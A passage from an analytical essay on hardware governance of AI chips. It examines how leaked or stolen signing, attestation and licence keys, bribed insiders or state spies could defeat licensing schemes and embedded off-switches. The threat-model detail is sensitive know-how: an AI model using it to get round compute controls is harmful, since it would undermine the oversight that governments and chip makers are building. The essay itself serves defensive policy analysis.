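| The key that certifies attestation keys | The same | Invent any number of apparently genuine chips |
| Firmware signing keys | Firmware-based licensing; FlexHEG rules | Remove the restriction from every chip that trusts the keys |
| Licence signing keys | Offline licensing; embedded off-switches | Write unlimited licences |
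| Access to the licensing system, without the keys | The same | Order licences until someone notices |

On-site inspections do not depend on any of these secrets, although an inspector could take a bribe.

The table also shows a weakness in a common argument for these locks. Petrie and Ansari both accept that a skilled attacker could defeat the protection on a single chip, but expect that repeating the work on thousands would be very hard. But somebody who has a firmware or licence key can unlock each additional chip with almost no extra work. As the hardware becomes harder to attack, stealing a key becomes more attractive by comparison.

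### Replacing a leaked key

In the firmware design, the chip maker can replace a leaked licence key by releasing firmware with a new public key. Honest owners will install it, but a smuggler with forged licences will keep the old firmware, which still accepts them.

Petrie and Aarne suggest forcing updates by having each licence state the oldest firmware version it allows. This works only while the licence key is secret, because a forger with a leaked key can choose which version to write in the licence.

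The embedded off-switch has a different problem, because its public keys are part of the circuit and nobody can change them. Petrie built the keys in to avoid mistakes or tampering when a factory programs them. Petrie also recommends different keys for different batches of chips so that one leak does less damage, but this is awkward to combine with built-in keys. Chip factories print circuits from patterned masks, so a new key would require changing at least one mask.

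A key leak would then be impossible to fix, as with Boot Guard, but it would matter for less time than in a PC because AI chips become outdated faster. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that an older generation of chips stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches.

### Custody, insiders and mistakes in the proposals

The designers have considered stolen keys, but in less detail than attacks on the chip. Petrie recommends hardware security modules, physical access controls and a quorum of independent signers. The off-switch paper also covers the risk that someone destroys every licence key, which would permanently disable the chips. It recommends encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another copy to guard.

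The paper sets aside how authorisers decide on licences and does not discuss licences issued by mistake. This omission is important because a regulator deceived by a false application would sign a valid licence. In an earlier paper, Petrie recognises that smugglers would have to submit false applications and suggests random inspections to find missing chips. The regulator could then stop issuing licences for those chips.

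The 2024 paper is also clearer about insiders and bad releases. Petrie warns that an attacker could get a chip maker's employee to add a backdoor or produce modified firmware. A flawed but signed release could also remain useful indefinitely. Chips store a minimum firmware version, but it rises only when the owner installs an update that raises it, so an owner who wants the flaw can install the bad release and never update again. Petrie proposes testing every version thoroughly before release. That would help catch accidental flaws, but a dishonest insider might also control the tests.

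Petrie and Aarne list stolen authorisation keys as a threat and warn that, in one version of their tamper protection, a single rogue employee could leak the firmware that disabled chips need in order to run again. If a treaty relies on shared signing, a signature proves that a key holder approved an update, but a holder who wants to prove that they did not sign one would probably need evidence from every device containing their private key.

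CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes licences that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. It also recommends testing by friendly attackers and rewards for reporting software and hardware vulnerabilities. The testing and rewards could find a faulty licence check, but they are not aimed at stopping a bribed employee who has permission to sign.

Multiparty approval is the least developed of these ideas. Ansari rates it speculative when applied to large AI training runs, because nobody has built a prototype. It is also unclear how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories and what to do when one does not respond.

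### Few vendors, richer attackers

Data-centre chip vendors could plausibly guard keys better than phone makers have. Google had to send attestation keys to many manufacturers, and some were careless. Far fewer companies need to handle the keys for AI chips because, according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia designs most of the chips in use and TSMC makes them. These chips are also expensive enough to justify careful procedures, and each could generate its own attestation key, as phones do under Remote Key Provisioning. The known breaks of trusted execution on Intel and AMD processors were all technical attacks, which gives this argument some support.

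The 2022 theft from Nvidia exposed the private keys for two of its code-signing certificates, although both had expired. Petrie and Aarne note that several manufacturers make components for each AI accelerator, and that these components often have their own firmware. If a proposed control relies on one of these components, both its maker's signing key and the chip vendor's must be guarded.

Careful chip makers may not be able to protect the licence key, because they may not hold it. Petrie thinks they should probably not decide who gets licences, since they have a conflict of interest. If a government agency decided instead, it would hold the key, and its security could be better or worse than Nvidia's.

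The strongest reason for caution is how much a leak would be worth. Petrie designed the embedded off-switch to resist a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. One per cent of that budget would cover a $10 million bribe, more than 20 times what AT&T's best-paid insider received over five years. A state could spend more, threaten employees or place its own people at a vendor.

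States have already targeted the people who handle keys, as American and British spies did to steal SIM keys. A state would also not need to advertise its unlocks the way Swift Unlocks did, so investigators would have fewer leads.

Relying on a few careful vendors should make accidents like Clevo's rarer, but it offers less protection against a state, which would know exactly which companies to target. Dividing the licence key among rival governments would make it harder to obtain enough shares through one employer or one bribe. But if each licence needed signatures from three of five governments, any three could refuse to sign, and every chip that depended on the licences would shut down once its existing licence ran out.
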